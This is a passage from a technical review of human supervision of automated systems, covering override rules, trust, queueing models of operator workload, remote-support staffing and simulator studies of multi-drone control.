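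An alternative is to help the pilot decide faster. The message "Engine failure" means "stop" below V1 and "go" above it, so the pilot has to interpret it under pressure. Inagaki proposed displaying "Go" or "Abort" instead, and showed that the pilot could keep authority at all times only if the display gave such direct support. However, Inagaki, Takae and Moray found in experiments that improved displays alone did not make decisions as accurate as switching authority between pilot and computer did. Aircraft designers also remove some decisions by delaying alarms. For instance, if an engine catches fire during take-off, the fire bell may not ring until the aircraft reaches 400 feet.

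Many designers object to giving a computer this authority because they believe a person should always have the final say. A computer can also fail, and watching for failures adds to the pilot's work. Inagaki accepts that reliability is a problem but cites a reply by Rouse, an early researcher on adaptive automation, that people have the least capacity to manage an aid when they need it most. This argument is persuasive for the last second before V1. But the aircraft speed at which authority should pass to the computer depends on how often alerts are false and how often pilots hesitate, and the proof cannot provide those figures.

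Giving the machine more authority does not always shorten a task. Furukawa, Niwa and Inagaki simulated the emergency procedure for a ruptured steam generator tube in a nuclear plant, varying the reliability of both the operators and the automation. A veto rule (level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale) gave a shorter expected completion time than either a consent rule or level 7, at which the machine acts first and then informs the operator. Level 7 gave the lowest mental workload. It was presumably slower than the veto rule because operators could correct the automation's mistakes only after it had acted.

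### How operators decide in practice

Operators seldom know the probability of failure or how serious a mistake would be. Lee and Moray proposed that operators choose between automatic and manual control based on how much they trust the machine and how confident they are in their own ability to do the job. In the simplest version of this model, an operator takes over when self-confidence exceeds trust.

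Lee's (1992) dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, tested this idea on a simulated pasteurisation plant with three automatic controllers. Participants rated their trust and self-confidence as they ran the plant, and could switch between automatic and manual control. A model that combined the two ratings with each person's individual bias explained 60.9 to 86.5 per cent of the variance in the use of the controllers. A further experiment with different faults replicated the result, and the individual biases matched people's general attitudes to automation.

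The fit is good, but it does not show that the ratings caused the choices. Someone who has just run a pump by hand for ten minutes may feel more confident because of it.

Trust resembles an estimate of the probability that the machine will work, so this account partly agrees with the expected-cost rule. However, it leaves out the time lost to a needless override. If that loss were 300 seconds instead of 75, the threshold in the earlier example would rise from 0.11 to 0.33, but an operator who compared only trust and self-confidence would behave as before.

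Trust also takes time to adjust. In Lee's first experiment, even a temporary fault affected trust over several later trials. An operator may therefore continue to override a controller that is working properly again. A machine that has failed once may well fail again, so this is a mistake only if the operator overestimates the chance of another fault. Lee also found that operators monitored untrusted controllers more often, so distrust may help an operator notice a fault sooner but leave less attention for everything else.

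Experience and tiredness matter too. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention (2026)* found that novices stepped in early, while more experienced operators waited until the robot met an obstacle. Inagaki cites an experiment by Harris, Hancock and Arthur in which tired participants were less likely to switch on automation, even when they were supposed to use it.

### Rules by which the machine asks for help

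A supervisor who decides when to step in must keep watching. Alternatively, the machine can monitor itself and request help. *No Free Checker (2026)*, a survey of methods for checking robot behaviour, calls the first arrangement "human-gated" and the second "robot-gated". One robot-gated method, ThriftyDAgger, requests help when the robot's situation is unfamiliar or likely to lead to failure, within a limit on how much human intervention it may use. If a person can spare only ten interventions an hour, the threshold for asking must be high enough to keep requests near that number.

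A fixed threshold is easy to build but hard to set. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) argues that a preset limit on uncertainty cannot adapt as the robot learns and its behaviour changes. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, argue that confidence thresholds need tuning for each task. Their software agent instead asks the user a question when the expected benefit of an answer exceeds the burden on the user. In four domains, including medical diagnosis and flight booking, this method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives.

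Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, calculate how the cost of a question should affect a robot's decision to ask for help. Their robot has failed at a task and can act on its own diagnosis or ask a person first. A repair costs 1 unit, plus 10 if it is wrong, and a question costs 3. The person gives the right answer 80 per cent of the time, a useless one 15 per cent and a wrong one 5 per cent. If the robot's own diagnosis has a 40 per cent chance of being right, acting costs 7.0 units on average and asking costs 5.4. At 80 per cent, acting costs 3.0 and asking costs 4.8. The robot should therefore ask when its chance of being right is below about 59 per cent. If a question costs 1 unit, that threshold rises to 82 per cent, and if it costs 10, the robot should never ask.

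The amount of work left can also affect the decision. *Knowing When to Ask for Help (2026)* models a junior software agent that can pass a task to a more reliable senior one. Passing the task on early spares the junior most of the steps. Near the end, the junior has already done most of the work, so it should need stronger doubts before passing the task on.

All these rules require the machine to estimate its own chance of failure, and current systems often do this badly. Pathak and Krishna tested six open vision-language models, which interpret images and text together, on simulated robot failures. The models' stated confidence did not indicate whether they were right, and they did not change how often they asked questions when the penalty for asking changed fourfold. In three of the six combinations of model and failure type tested, moving the option "cannot be determined" from last to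 first cut the share of refusals from at least 78 per cent to 6 per cent or less.

Some errors came from missing data. A classifier using the robot's force sensors identified the cause of a failed grasp 99 per cent of the time, while no image-based method exceeded 55 per cent. A robot may therefore do better to check another sensor before interrupting anyone.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found similar problems in eight language models, none of them among the strongest of late 2026. When the researchers supplied an accuracy figure with each decision, GPT-5-mini began to hand over most decisions only when the figure fell to about 53 per cent, while four other models did so even above 90 per cent. Without the figure, the models overestimated their own accuracy in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition. Training one model to calculate the expected costs made its choices almost perfect, including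 on a type of task it had not been trained on, but its score fell to about 84 per cent when the researchers removed the accuracy figure. A model can apparently learn the expected-cost rule fairly easily, but it still needs a reliable estimate of its own accuracy, which for now should come from testing.

Signals inside the model that controls a robot can also indicate when the robot needs help. *INSIGHT* (Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald, 2025) used a model that turns images and instructions into arm movements, and measured its uncertainty about each small piece of its output. A classifier that tracked how this uncertainty changed within each step was right about the need for help 89 per cent of the time in familiar conditions. Thresholds on a single uncertainty score were right 50 per cent of the time or less.

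When an expert had labelled every step, the classifier first requested help after an average of 5.6 steps in failing runs, but it also made 0.7 requests per successful run. When it had learned only from whether each run succeeded, it first requested help after 7.9 steps in failing runs and made 0.12 requests per successful run. The version trained on step labels suits tasks in which a missed failure does far more harm than an interruption. Both versions became less reliable when the researchers changed the objects and their positions.

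*Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026) compared a fixed rule for requesting help with a learned one in a physical trial. Twenty people each supervised a four-legged robot in three ten-minute sessions while also checking the objects it detected. The fixed rule raised an alert if the robot moved less than 4 centimetres for more than 12 seconds, or if the explored area did not grow for 10 seconds. The learned rule was derived from 134 simulated missions and was designed to request help when the robot was unlikely to make progress alone and a person was likely to be useful.

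| | No alerts | Fixed rule | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
| Alerts per session | none | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts followed by a successful intervention | none | 47% | 63% |
| Time from alert to renewed progress | none | 14.0 s | 11.0 s |

The learned rule led to 14 per cent more exploration than the fixed rule with about a third fewer alerts, and participants reported a lower workload. The three-second difference in recovery time was not statistically significant. In simulation, where artificial users modelled on experts responded immediately, the learned rule had cut recovery time from 70.5 to 29.1 seconds, so the simulation was a poor guide to the time saved with real people.

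Jiang and colleagues also estimated what would have happened without help. They replayed each of 40 simulated situations under closely matched conditions, once with an intervention and once without. The robot explored 7.7 square metres more on average with help.

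## Models of how waiting for a supervisor lengthens a mission

A rule for when to step in helps only if the supervisor is free to follow it. A supervisor of several machines may be busy with one when another gets stuck, and the second machine must wait. Models of this waiting estimate how many machines one person can handle and how much longer each machine takes to finish its work.

### Fan-out

Suppose a robot has a neglect time of 120 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of its supervisor's attention. While it works alone, the supervisor has time to help four other robots for 30 seconds each. By then the first robot needs attention again, so one person can handle five:

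fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1 = 120 ÷ 30 + 1 = 5

Olsen and Wood proposed this formula for ground robots. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) reports that in their simulated search task, adding robots brought diminishing returns beyond about eight.

Researchers still use fan-out to choose fleet sizes. *FleetScape* (2026), a paper on a mixed-reality display for supervising drones, reports pilot studies in which replanning a route took about 51 seconds, manual control about 38, and a take-off about 5. Each drone needed an interaction every 263 seconds on average. Half of the interactions were take-offs, so the average interaction took between 22 and 28 seconds, which gives a fan-out of roughly 9 to 12.

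The same number can also be a minimum. In *Human-in-the-Loop Task and Motion Planning for Imitation Learning* (2023), a person demonstrates the difficult parts of tasks to a fleet of robot arms, and the aim is to keep that person busy. With the times in the example above, that would take at least five arms. Leaving an arm waiting for its demonstration does little harm, whereas leaving a search robot waiting may delay the mission.

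*An Analysis of Heterogeneity in Futuristic Unmanned Vehicle Systems* (Nehme and Cummings, 2007) lists the assumptions behind fan-out: the supervisor responds to every request instantly, is never idle while a vehicle needs help, and always attends to the right vehicle. In the example, the supervisor can handle five robots without making any of them wait only if their requests come exactly 30 seconds apart.

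### Three kinds of wait time

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added waiting to the formula:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + wait time) + 1

When supervisors turn to a drone, they first have to recall what it was doing and work out what has changed, which lengthens the interaction. If this reorientation adds 10 seconds to the 30 in the earlier example, fan-out falls from 5 to 4. A drone also has to wait if the supervisor is still busy with another one. An average wait of 8 seconds brings the total to 48 seconds and fan-out to 3.5. The supervisor may also not realise that a drone needs help, which is a loss of situation awareness. If this adds another 12 seconds on average, the total is 60 seconds and fan-out is 3.

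Cummings and Mitchell measured such waits in a simulator. Twelve people, most of them with military or piloting experience, each supervised four drones on an attack mission in two 30-minute sessions, one with 7 events that required replanning and the other with 13. Each person used one of four planning displays, with three people per display. The displays ranged from a table of times to a veto rule, under which the drones armed and fired by themselves unless the operator objected within 30 seconds.

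| Source of delay | Average duration |
|---|---|
| Interaction, including reorientation | 81.5 s |
| Queue | 35.0 s |
| Unnoticed problem | 263.7 s |

Unnoticed problems accounted for 63 per cent of the waiting in the easier session and 72 per cent in the harder one. When Cummings and Mitchell put the harder session's waits into the formula, predicted capacity fell by 36 to 67 per cent, depending on the display. The 36 per cent drop occurred under the veto rule, where operators no longer had to trigger each shot but still had to notice when a drone's route needed changing.

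Only three people used each display, so the exact percentages are weak evidence. The researchers also inferred lost awareness from inactivity, so an operator who had seen a problem and was still thinking about it would presumably have counted as unaware. They could not measure reorientation separately from the rest of the interaction. The simulation ran several times faster than a real mission, so its waits in seconds do not apply to real drones.

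When a drone queues, the formula counts the same seconds twice, as waiting for that drone and as interaction for the drone the operator is working on. The formula also keeps the queue wait fixed, although a smaller team would have shorter queues. The double counting may make the formula's limit on team size too low, although Cummings and Mitchell describe it as an upper limit.

### Queues for one supervisor

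Queueing theory calculates how long a request waits from how busy the supervisor is. In the standard model, requests arrive at random from a large fleet and one supervisor answers them in order. Handling times vary randomly around an average, following an exponential distribution. If the average is 30 seconds and the load is the share of time the supervisor is busy, then

mean wait = 30 seconds × load ÷ (1 − load)

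These illustrative figures follow from the formula:

| Load | Requests per hour | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60 | 30 s |
| 80% | 96 | 120 s |
| 95% | 114 | 570 s |

Between the last two rows, requests rise by 19 per cent and the wait becomes almost five times as long, because a supervisor at 95 per cent load has very little spare time to clear a queue that builds up by chance. A machine that makes ten requests during a mission would wait a total of 5 minutes at 50 per cent load, 20 minutes at 80 per cent and 95 minutes at 95 per cent.

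Waits are shorter in a small team because a machine that is already waiting makes no new requests. The next table, also illustrative, applies the random model to the robots from the fan-out example. Each robot must complete 20 minutes of work on its own and needs help every two minutes on average.

| Robots | Supervisor busy | Mean wait per request | Time each robot needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0 s | 25 min |
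| 3 | 55% | 14 s | 27 min |
| 5 | 80% | 37 s | 31 min |
| 8 | 97% | 98 s | 41 min |

According to the fan-out formula, each of five robots should finish in 25 minutes. When requests come at random times, each takes 31 minutes, even though the supervisor is idle a fifth of the time. With eight robots, each takes even longer, but the team does about 21 per cent more work per hour than a team of five. Fan-out is therefore not a sharp limit. A larger team may suit a mission that has to cover as much ground as possible, while a smaller one may be better when each robot has to finish quickly.

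### Surges

The formula for the mean wait applies only while the staff can keep up on average. Suppose 70 remote workers each answer two requests a minute, or 140 in total, and requests suddenly rise to 200 a minute. The queue then grows by 60 a minute, so after half an hour 1,800 requests are waiting.

*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) applies Little's law to human review of AI output. Under this law, the expected delay equals the backlog divided by the rate at which people clear it. With 1,800 requests waiting and staff clearing 140 a minute, a new request waits about 13 minutes. If new requests then drop to 120 a minute, the staff shorten the queue by only 20 a minute and need 90 minutes to clear it. A surge in requests can begin when one event affects many vehicles at once, as a power cut in San Francisco did to robotaxis.

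### Crandall and Cummings's models of attention

Supervisors do not always answer requests in order, nor should they always. Suppose several software agents have questions that only a person can answer, the agents have no other work, and every answer takes equally long. According to *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, the person should first answer the agent whose delay does the most harm. Real supervisors have to judge that harm under time pressure.

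Crandall, Cummings and Nehme, in *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, built a simulation from records of how people actually divided their attention. It has four parts:

- how a vehicle's state changes while the operator works on it
- how its state changes while the operator leaves it alone
- how long the operator takes before turning to another vehicle
- which vehicle the operator chooses

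The simulation draws from recorded examples of each part, one after another, until the mission ends.

In the experiment, 64 people directed simulated vehicles to collect objects from a building within eight minutes, and lost any vehicle still inside when time ran out. Each person supervised teams of two, four, six and eight vehicles. Sixteen people used a basic system, and the researchers modelled only those sessions. They then edited the recorded examples to predict how three improved systems would perform. To simulate a visual search aid, they shortened the searches by about five seconds on average. To simulate a veto rule, they changed long idle periods so that the vehicle chose its own destination after 15 seconds.

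With the visual aid, every prediction fell within the 95 per cent confidence interval of the observed results. With the veto rule, the predictions for objects collected also fell within their intervals, but two-vehicle teams lost more vehicles than the model predicted. Crandall and colleagues suggest that operators may have trusted the automation too much, an effect the model could not represent. With both improvements, the model overestimated the objects collected and underestimated the vehicles lost at every team size, although only one prediction fell outside its interval. The researchers had already scaled the predictions to remove the model's errors on the basic system, so the test was somewhat easier than it looks.

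*Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control* (Crandall, Cummings and colleagues, 2011) used the model to calculate which robot an operator should help in each situation. For eight-robot teams, the model predicted that following these calculations would give a score nearly three points higher than when operators chose. Twelve new participants then tried a version in which software chose the robot.

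The model's first forecast failed because a computer upgrade had made the mouse's scroll wheel more sensitive, which cut the average visual search from 20 seconds to 15. Even with the new search times, the model overestimated how many objects would be collected and predicted fewer than half the observed robot losses. Interactions took 1.6 seconds longer than in the original data, partly because operators had to work out the situation of a robot they had not chosen.

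Once the researchers included the extra 1.6 seconds, the predictions fell within the confidence intervals. But they could measure this delay only by running the experiment that the model was meant to predict. Participants scored no higher when the software chose for them than when they chose for themselves. Crandall and colleagues concluded that such models should guide operators' attention without dictating it. That seems right for missions where small changes in handling time alter the best plan.

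### Staffing remote support

The same calculations can estimate how many remote workers a driverless fleet needs. *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) reports Goodall's estimate for a future in which all American driving is automated. If a car needs help once every 397 hours and each request takes five minutes, 19,072 remote operators working in shifts would be enough.

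Americans drive about 101 billion hours a year, so these requests would occupy about 2,400 people at a time on average. The rest of the staff presumably cover other shifts, busy hours and the spare capacity that keeps waits short. The rate of one request per 397 hours comes from how often Waymo's automated system disengaged in California in 2018. Driverless taxis may now request remote help at a different rate, and the estimate changes roughly in proportion to that rate.

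About 11.5 million cars are on American roads at an average moment. If 1 per cent of them asked for help at once, the full workforce of 19,072 operators would take about half an hour to clear the requests.

In *Beyond Safety Drivers*, Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2019) consider a service that tries to send guidance before a car needs help. As the car approaches an uncertain situation, software simulates many ways it might develop. Several remote workers each choose or draw a path for one of these scenarios, and the car receives the paths before it reaches the situation. Each uncertain situation therefore creates a batch of tasks for the workers.

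Average workload is a poor guide to staffing for such batches. Suppose that each minute one car sends a batch of 20 tasks that take six seconds each. This keeps two people busy on average, but answering all 20 tasks at once takes 20 people. Daw and colleagues therefore calculate the probability that the tasks exceed the staff's capacity. Their model allows requests to cluster in time, and they conclude that remote support is already substantially more efficient than a safety driver in every car.

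Teleoperation needs far more staff because the operator drives remotely for the whole trip. *An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation of Teleoperated Driving in Freight Transport Operations* (Madadi, Nadi and colleagues, 2023) simulates remote truck driving in the Netherlands. A truck requests an operator when it has finished loading or unloading, joins a queue if nobody is free, and keeps the operator until the trip ends. Operators must also rest after a set number of hours.

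In every scenario, at most 0.6 operators per truck were needed to avoid any delay, and 0.4 were enough if the company accepted small delays. The savings come from the time trucks spend at loading docks, when they need no driver. Madadi and colleagues left out everything drivers do besides driving, so a company whose drivers also unload would still need someone at the dock.

Even short waits for human support can make delivery robots late more often than human transporters. *A State Based Dispatch Controller for Hospital Delivery Robots* (2026) simulated robots that share support staff. With two robots, the mean wait for support was 1.86 minutes under one dispatch rule and 2.80 minutes under another. Every robot fleet tested made more late deliveries than human transporters alone, although the increase with two robots under the first rule was only 0.37 percentage points. The study attributes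 the increase to human support and queues, not to robots running out of power.

### Handling times and rework

The simplest models assume that every request takes the same time, but variation can lengthen waits even when the average handling time falls. If 96 requests arrive at random each hour and each takes exactly 30 seconds, the mean wait is 60 seconds. If better software then cuts nine in ten requests to 10 seconds while the rest take 150 seconds, the average handling time falls to 24 seconds. The mean wait still rises to 87 seconds, because several short requests may have to wait behind a long one. *Queue & AI* (2026) reaches a similar result for office teams that check AI output, with less human time per task but longer waits across the workflow.

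Unsuccessful help adds work too. If one request in five comes back because the first answer did not solve the problem, 96 new requests an hour become 120 interactions. At 30 seconds each, these fill the hour, and the queue grows without limit. Mobility Engineering Technology's *Queuing Model for Supervisory Control of Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* describes a US Navy model in which tasks can return to an operator, vehicle or program that has already handled them.

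People also work at different speeds depending on how busy they are. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which performance fell significantly when operators were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. *Mixed Human-Robot Team Surveillance* (2013) therefore schedules rest periods to keep workload in a range where the operator's response speed varies little. In a simulation by Nehme and Cummings, operators who were either very busy or underused took longer to notice vehicles, by up to a quarter of the neglect time. Performance fell sharply as operators became busier, but this is weak evidence because the researchers had built that relationship into the model.

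### One request at a time and independent machines

Most of these models also assume that a supervisor handles one request at a time. *Introducing ROADS* (2025) tested remote operators who helped automated vehicles past roadworks, and found that they could handle several requests in parallel, within limits. Participants were more satisfied with two requests than with one. But they were alert and rested, so the result may not hold at the end of a long shift.

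The assumption that each robot's delay is independent matters more for robot teams. If three drones delivering separate parcels wait 10, 20 and 90 seconds for help, they lose 120 seconds in total. But if none can continue until all three are ready, each loses 90 seconds, for a total of 270, and the supervisor should first help the drone that is holding up the others.

ASSURE's *Establish Pilot Proficiency Requirements* (2022), a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration, separately modelled one supervisor with up to 100 independent delivery drones and one with up to 11 drones that coordinate while lighting controlled fires along a ridge. Its review of about 100 earlier papers found no field studies in which drones flew missions like those planned for actual operations.

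## Simulator experiments with operators of several unmanned vehicles

In a simulator, researchers can give different people the same mission and change the override rule or the display. Most of the simulated missions described here lasted a fixed 10, 20 or 30 minutes, so they can't show whether an override made a mission end sooner. They can show how long vehicles waited for an operator's attention and how many targets a team reached.

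### Four drones and four displays

Cummings and Mitchell's wait times came from an experiment that also compared four ways of supporting the operator. Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005) give the fuller results in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*. In each 30-minute session, the four drones had to attack 19 targets. At each target, there were 10 seconds to arm the weapon and then 20 seconds to fire it.

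| Display | What the computer did | Who started each attack |
|---|---|---|
| Table | Listed the targets and times | Operator |
| Timeline | Drew the same schedule as coloured bars | Operator |
| Timeline with advice | Marked busy periods ahead and recommended postponing a target | Operator |
| Timeline with veto rule | Armed and fired on schedule | Computer, unless the operator objected |

At least one drone needed attention for an average of 346 seconds per session, or 19 per cent of the time, with a range of 31 to 890 seconds. Total waiting time was shortest under the veto rule. The difference between the veto rule and the table was statistically significant (p = 0.022, meaning that a difference this large would be rare if the displays worked equally well). For the timeline with advice (p = 0.053) and the plain timeline (p = 0.078), the p-values were slightly above the usual threshold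 of 0.05. Each display had three operators, so one unusually quick person could have changed the order.

Part of the advantage comes from how the researchers defined waiting. Their definition included drones that were ready to arm or fire but had no command to do so, and under the veto rule the computer gave those commands on time. The rule did less to reduce waiting caused by unnoticed problems, such as a drone flying through a danger area. This made up most of the waiting, and the display had no significant overall effect on it, although the average was lowest under the veto rule.

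The veto window itself seems to have added almost no time. The notice appeared up to 30 seconds before an action was due, and a drone that was on schedule reached its target 30 seconds before it could arm. The operator could therefore object while the drone was circling, which it would have done anyway. If the computer had announced each attack only when the drone was ready to fire, the window would have outlasted the 20-second firing period.

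Scores, which depended mainly on the targets destroyed, differed less between displays than waiting times did. In the session with 13 changes of plan, scores were significantly higher with the veto rule than with the timeline with advice, but not significantly higher than with the other two displays. In the session with 7 changes, the display made no significant difference. Longer waits caused by unnoticed problems correlated with lower scores (−0.89), partly because a missed target both lost points and added 30 seconds to the waiting time.

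### What the veto rule cost

Headquarters sometimes cancelled a target during a session, and the operator had to make sure that no drone attacked it. Mitchell and colleagues report that operators under the veto rule destroyed more cancelled targets than operators with either of the other timelines, and attribute this to complacency.

The evidence for complacency is weak. Participants made eight such errors across all four displays, seven of them in the harder session, and the differences between displays were not significant. Operators with the table made the most errors, even though they had to start every attack themselves. Requiring operators to approve or start an attack does not protect a cancelled target if they have forgotten the cancellation.

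Under the veto rule, operators correctly cancelled an arming or firing in 13 cases. They used the veto box in five of these cases. In the other eight they deleted the target from the drone's plan, which took more steps. Mitchell and colleagues interpret this as a sign that operators understood the situation well. An experimenter who timed only the use of the veto box would have missed most of the successful overrides.

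The veto rule also did not clearly free operators for other work. Participants had to answer their commanders' questions by text message, and those with the table replied more slowly than those with the plain timeline or the timeline with advice. Reply times under the veto rule did not differ significantly from those with the table. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that operators had to work harder to keep track of actions they no longer performed.

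### How advice led to longer waits

The timeline with advice gave the worst results in the harder session. It warned operators of busy periods and recommended asking headquarters to postpone particular targets. Headquarters could refuse, and a late request was unlikely to succeed. Postponing one target could also create a conflict with another.

Operators with this display made the most requests. Many kept asking for the same postponement until the last moment, even though giving up on the target would have helped the drone reach the next one on time. They also tried to perfect the schedule far into the future while other drones needed immediate attention. Users of the plain timeline, which showed the same schedule without the warnings, did not do this. Mitchell and colleagues think the problem may be specific to their design, which put no limit on how many future clashes it marked and did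 not show how uncertain they were.

The time an operator spends on one drone can harm the others even if the override is reasonable. In one session, an operator became confused about a route after a new target appeared, tried several wrong routes and then abandoned the drone. The drone circled one target for more than seven minutes and missed its remaining three, but the operator kept at least two of the other drones close to their plans. Another operator, trying to rescue everything, left one drone circling for almost five minutes, sent a second through a danger area and missed targets with the other two. Once he stopped trying to hit targets with the first drone, his results with the rest improved greatly.

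### Consent compared with veto

None of the four displays used a consent rule (level 5 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale), because Mitchell and colleagues considered it similar to the veto rule at level 6. However, they report that Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) had found a consent rule to work better than manual control or a veto rule for people supervising several simulated drones.

Mitchell and colleagues treated their timeline with advice as the nearest equivalent to that consent rule, and were surprised that it performed so badly. The comparison is loose, because operators given the advice still had to request the change and start every attack by hand, whereas a consent rule requires only one approval. The two experiments are therefore compatible, and they do not settle the choice between consent and veto.

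Whether it is faster to require an operator's consent for each action or only to allow a veto probably depends on how often the machine is wrong. If a planner proposes 20 actions and each approval delays a drone by 10 seconds, the consent rule loses 200 seconds. Suppose the veto rule does not delay correct actions, but the operator fails to stop one wrong action in three, and each of those loses 150 seconds. Each wrong proposal then loses an average of 50 seconds, so the veto rule loses less time than the consent rule only when fewer than four of the 20 proposals are wrong. This calculation somewhat favours the consent rule, because it assumes that a person who has approved 15 good proposals in a row will still catch a bad one.

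The operator's background may matter less than the rule's designers expect. A civil experiment with an unmanned-aircraft simulator used both rules with pilots, air traffic controllers and people who were neither, and the groups did not differ significantly. This does not show that they performed equally well, since a small experiment can easily miss a real difference.

### An aircraft that can decline or alter an override

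The machine may also have to accept a supervisor's command before it takes effect. Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues tested four such arrangements in *Run Time Assurance and Human AI Fluency in Crewed Autonomous Intelligence Surveillance*, using one simulated aircraft with an operator on board. The operator searched for ships while software flew the aircraft. The analysis covers 27 people, 22 of whom had no flight experience.

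| Behaviour of the software | What happened when the operator chose a new destination |
|---|---|
| Basic | The aircraft went there at once |
| Collaborative | The software treated the choice as a request, and displayed an alert if it could not comply |
| Collision avoidance | The aircraft went there but flew around the ships' weapon zones |
| Search optimisation | The aircraft went there at once, and the operator could also ask for a better search pattern and accept or reject it |

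The collision-avoidance behaviour relied on a control barrier function, a mathematical limit on how fast a system may approach a forbidden state. Let h be a quantity that is positive in safe positions and zero at the edge of the danger. The controller changes the operator's command as little as it needs to in order to keep

rate of change of h ≥ −α(h)

where α is a function that equals zero when h is zero. As a simplified example, let h be the distance to the edge of a weapon zone in metres, and let α(h) be 0.05h per second. At 2,000 metres, the aircraft may close on the zone at up to 100 metres per second. At 500 metres the limit is 25, and at the edge it is zero, so the aircraft has to turn and follow the edge. The operator's command takes full effect far from the danger and gradually loses its effect close to it.

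This protection can lengthen the trip. If the operator picks a point directly across a zone with a radius of 5 kilometres, the straight path through the zone is 10 kilometres long and the path around its edge is 15.7 kilometres. At 100 metres per second, the detour takes an extra 57 seconds. Noticing the zone and plotting the detour by hand might easily take an operator longer than that.

Each participant tried all four behaviours in an easy version of the task, with 10 ships moving at 5 knots, and a hard one, with 20 ships at 15 knots. Agbeyibor and colleagues found that both the software's behaviour and the task's complexity significantly affected how well person and software worked together, which they assessed through trust, situation awareness, workload, perceived performance and interaction logs. These measures do not show how much time was gained or lost. Only one of the behaviours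 could avoid ships by itself, so the behaviours differed in skill as well as authority, and the experiment cannot isolate the effect of the override rule.

### Correcting a planner's proposals

The clearest gains from human intervention come from a search task. In *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*, Cummings, How and colleagues used four simulated vehicles: a rotary-wing drone, a fixed-wing drone, a boat and an armed drone. The team had to find moving targets, track them and destroy the hostile ones.

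The vehicles divided tasks by auction. Each one calculated how much a task would improve its own plan and bid that amount, and the highest bidder took the task. When the software found a better overall plan, a button lit up and the operator could accept the plan, reject it, or ask for a version that included other tasks. The operator could also send the vehicles to search a particular area at any time. The vehicles followed the old plan until the operator approved a new one, so a slow answer did not leave them idle.

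Thirty-one people each completed three ten-minute sessions. The software could produce a new plan about every 10 seconds, but the researchers held plans back so that prompts to look at them came every 30, 45 or 120 seconds. Only nine participants consistently looked at the plans when prompted, and these nine changed about 30 per cent of the plans. The researchers compared them with a single operator following a script, who accepted every plan, generally within half a second, and never added a search area.

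| Measure | Nine participants compared with the scripted operator |
|---|---|
| Area searched | Up to 30% more with prompts every 30 or 45 seconds, no significant difference at 120 seconds |
| Targets found | More than 20% more at every interval, and up to 50% more |
| Time targets stayed tracked | No measurable improvement |
| Hostile targets destroyed | No significant difference |

The planner's short range plausibly explains the gain in targets. The software planned searches only four waypoints ahead, because the number of possible paths grew exponentially with their length, but a person could see that a distant corner of the map was still unsearched and send a vehicle there. Tracking required rapid calculations of where several moving targets would be, and the software already tracked them 79 to 99 per cent of the time. In attacks, the software kept the armed drone close to its target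 until permission arrived, so the drone was in position however long the operator took to decide.

If a team finds targets at a steady rate, a 50 per cent gain means the planner alone would need 15 minutes to find as many targets as a guided search finds in ten. It would need longer if the team found the easy targets first.

However, the 50 per cent figure describes the best operators under the most favourable condition. These nine participants performed significantly better than the other 22, who ignored the prompts or followed them only sometimes, so the average benefit across all 31 was probably smaller. Cummings and colleagues also cite a separate analysis by Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010), in which operators who refused to work with the planner increased their own workload and could make the whole system perform worse.

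Correcting plans may not have been the main source of the gain. Unlike the nine participants, the scripted operator never changed a plan and never added a search area. Adding a search area in good time is closer to planning than to correcting a mistake. A third scripted operator who added search areas but accepted every plan would have separated the two effects.

### How often a planner should interrupt

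More frequent prompts did not improve the search. The nine participants covered significantly less ground with prompts every 30 seconds than with prompts every 120 seconds. Area searched and targets found did not differ significantly between the 45-second and 120-second intervals.

Operators were busy for an average of only 44 per cent of the time, well below the 70 per cent at which performance tends to suffer, and this did not differ significantly between the intervals. Overload is therefore an unlikely explanation, and switching between tasks may be a better one. The experiment used a single screen, so an operator who opened the plan comparison lost sight of the map and then had to find their place again. If each return took only the 1.6 extra seconds that Crandall and colleagues measured when software chose the robot, 20 prompts would take up 32 seconds of a ten-minute session and five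 would take up 8.

The software also did better with fewer interruptions. Even with the scripted operator, the area searched rose steadily as the interval lengthened. The vehicles searched when they had no other task, and they received new tracking and attack tasks only when the operator approved the next plan. A longer interval therefore left them more time to search, though the other tasks may have suffered. The larger search area was a side effect of the designers' decision to make searching the default. If the vehicles had stopped to wait for each new plan, the same delay would have reduced the area searched.

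### Changing the planner's goals

An operator who keeps correcting a planner in the same way might do better to change what the planner optimizes for. Clare, Cummings and colleagues tested this in *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm*, using a later version of the same simulator. Its planner scored possible plans with an objective function, a formula that weighed five goals against each other: covering new ground, searching areas chosen by the operator, tracking targets, destroying hostile ones and saving fuel.

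Thirty people took part in three equal groups. One group could not change the weights, another could give priority to one goal at a time, and the third could give priority to any combination. Everyone completed two 20-minute missions, one with fixed orders and one in which the orders changed every five minutes.

Being able to change the goals did not significantly affect the area searched, the targets found and tracked, or the hostile targets destroyed over the whole mission. It did help briefly at the start of the mission with changing orders, when the orders gave priority to a single task, finding targets. In the first five minutes, the group that could choose one goal found more targets than either of the other groups.

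That group also had to work around its controls, changing the goal 28.3 times per mission on average, or about once every 42 seconds, compared with 12.4 times for those who could combine goals. Three of its members destroyed a hostile target while their orders forbade it, which nobody in the other groups did. If the type of control had made no difference, all three would still have been in the same group about 9 per cent of the time, so this is a warning sign but not firm evidence.

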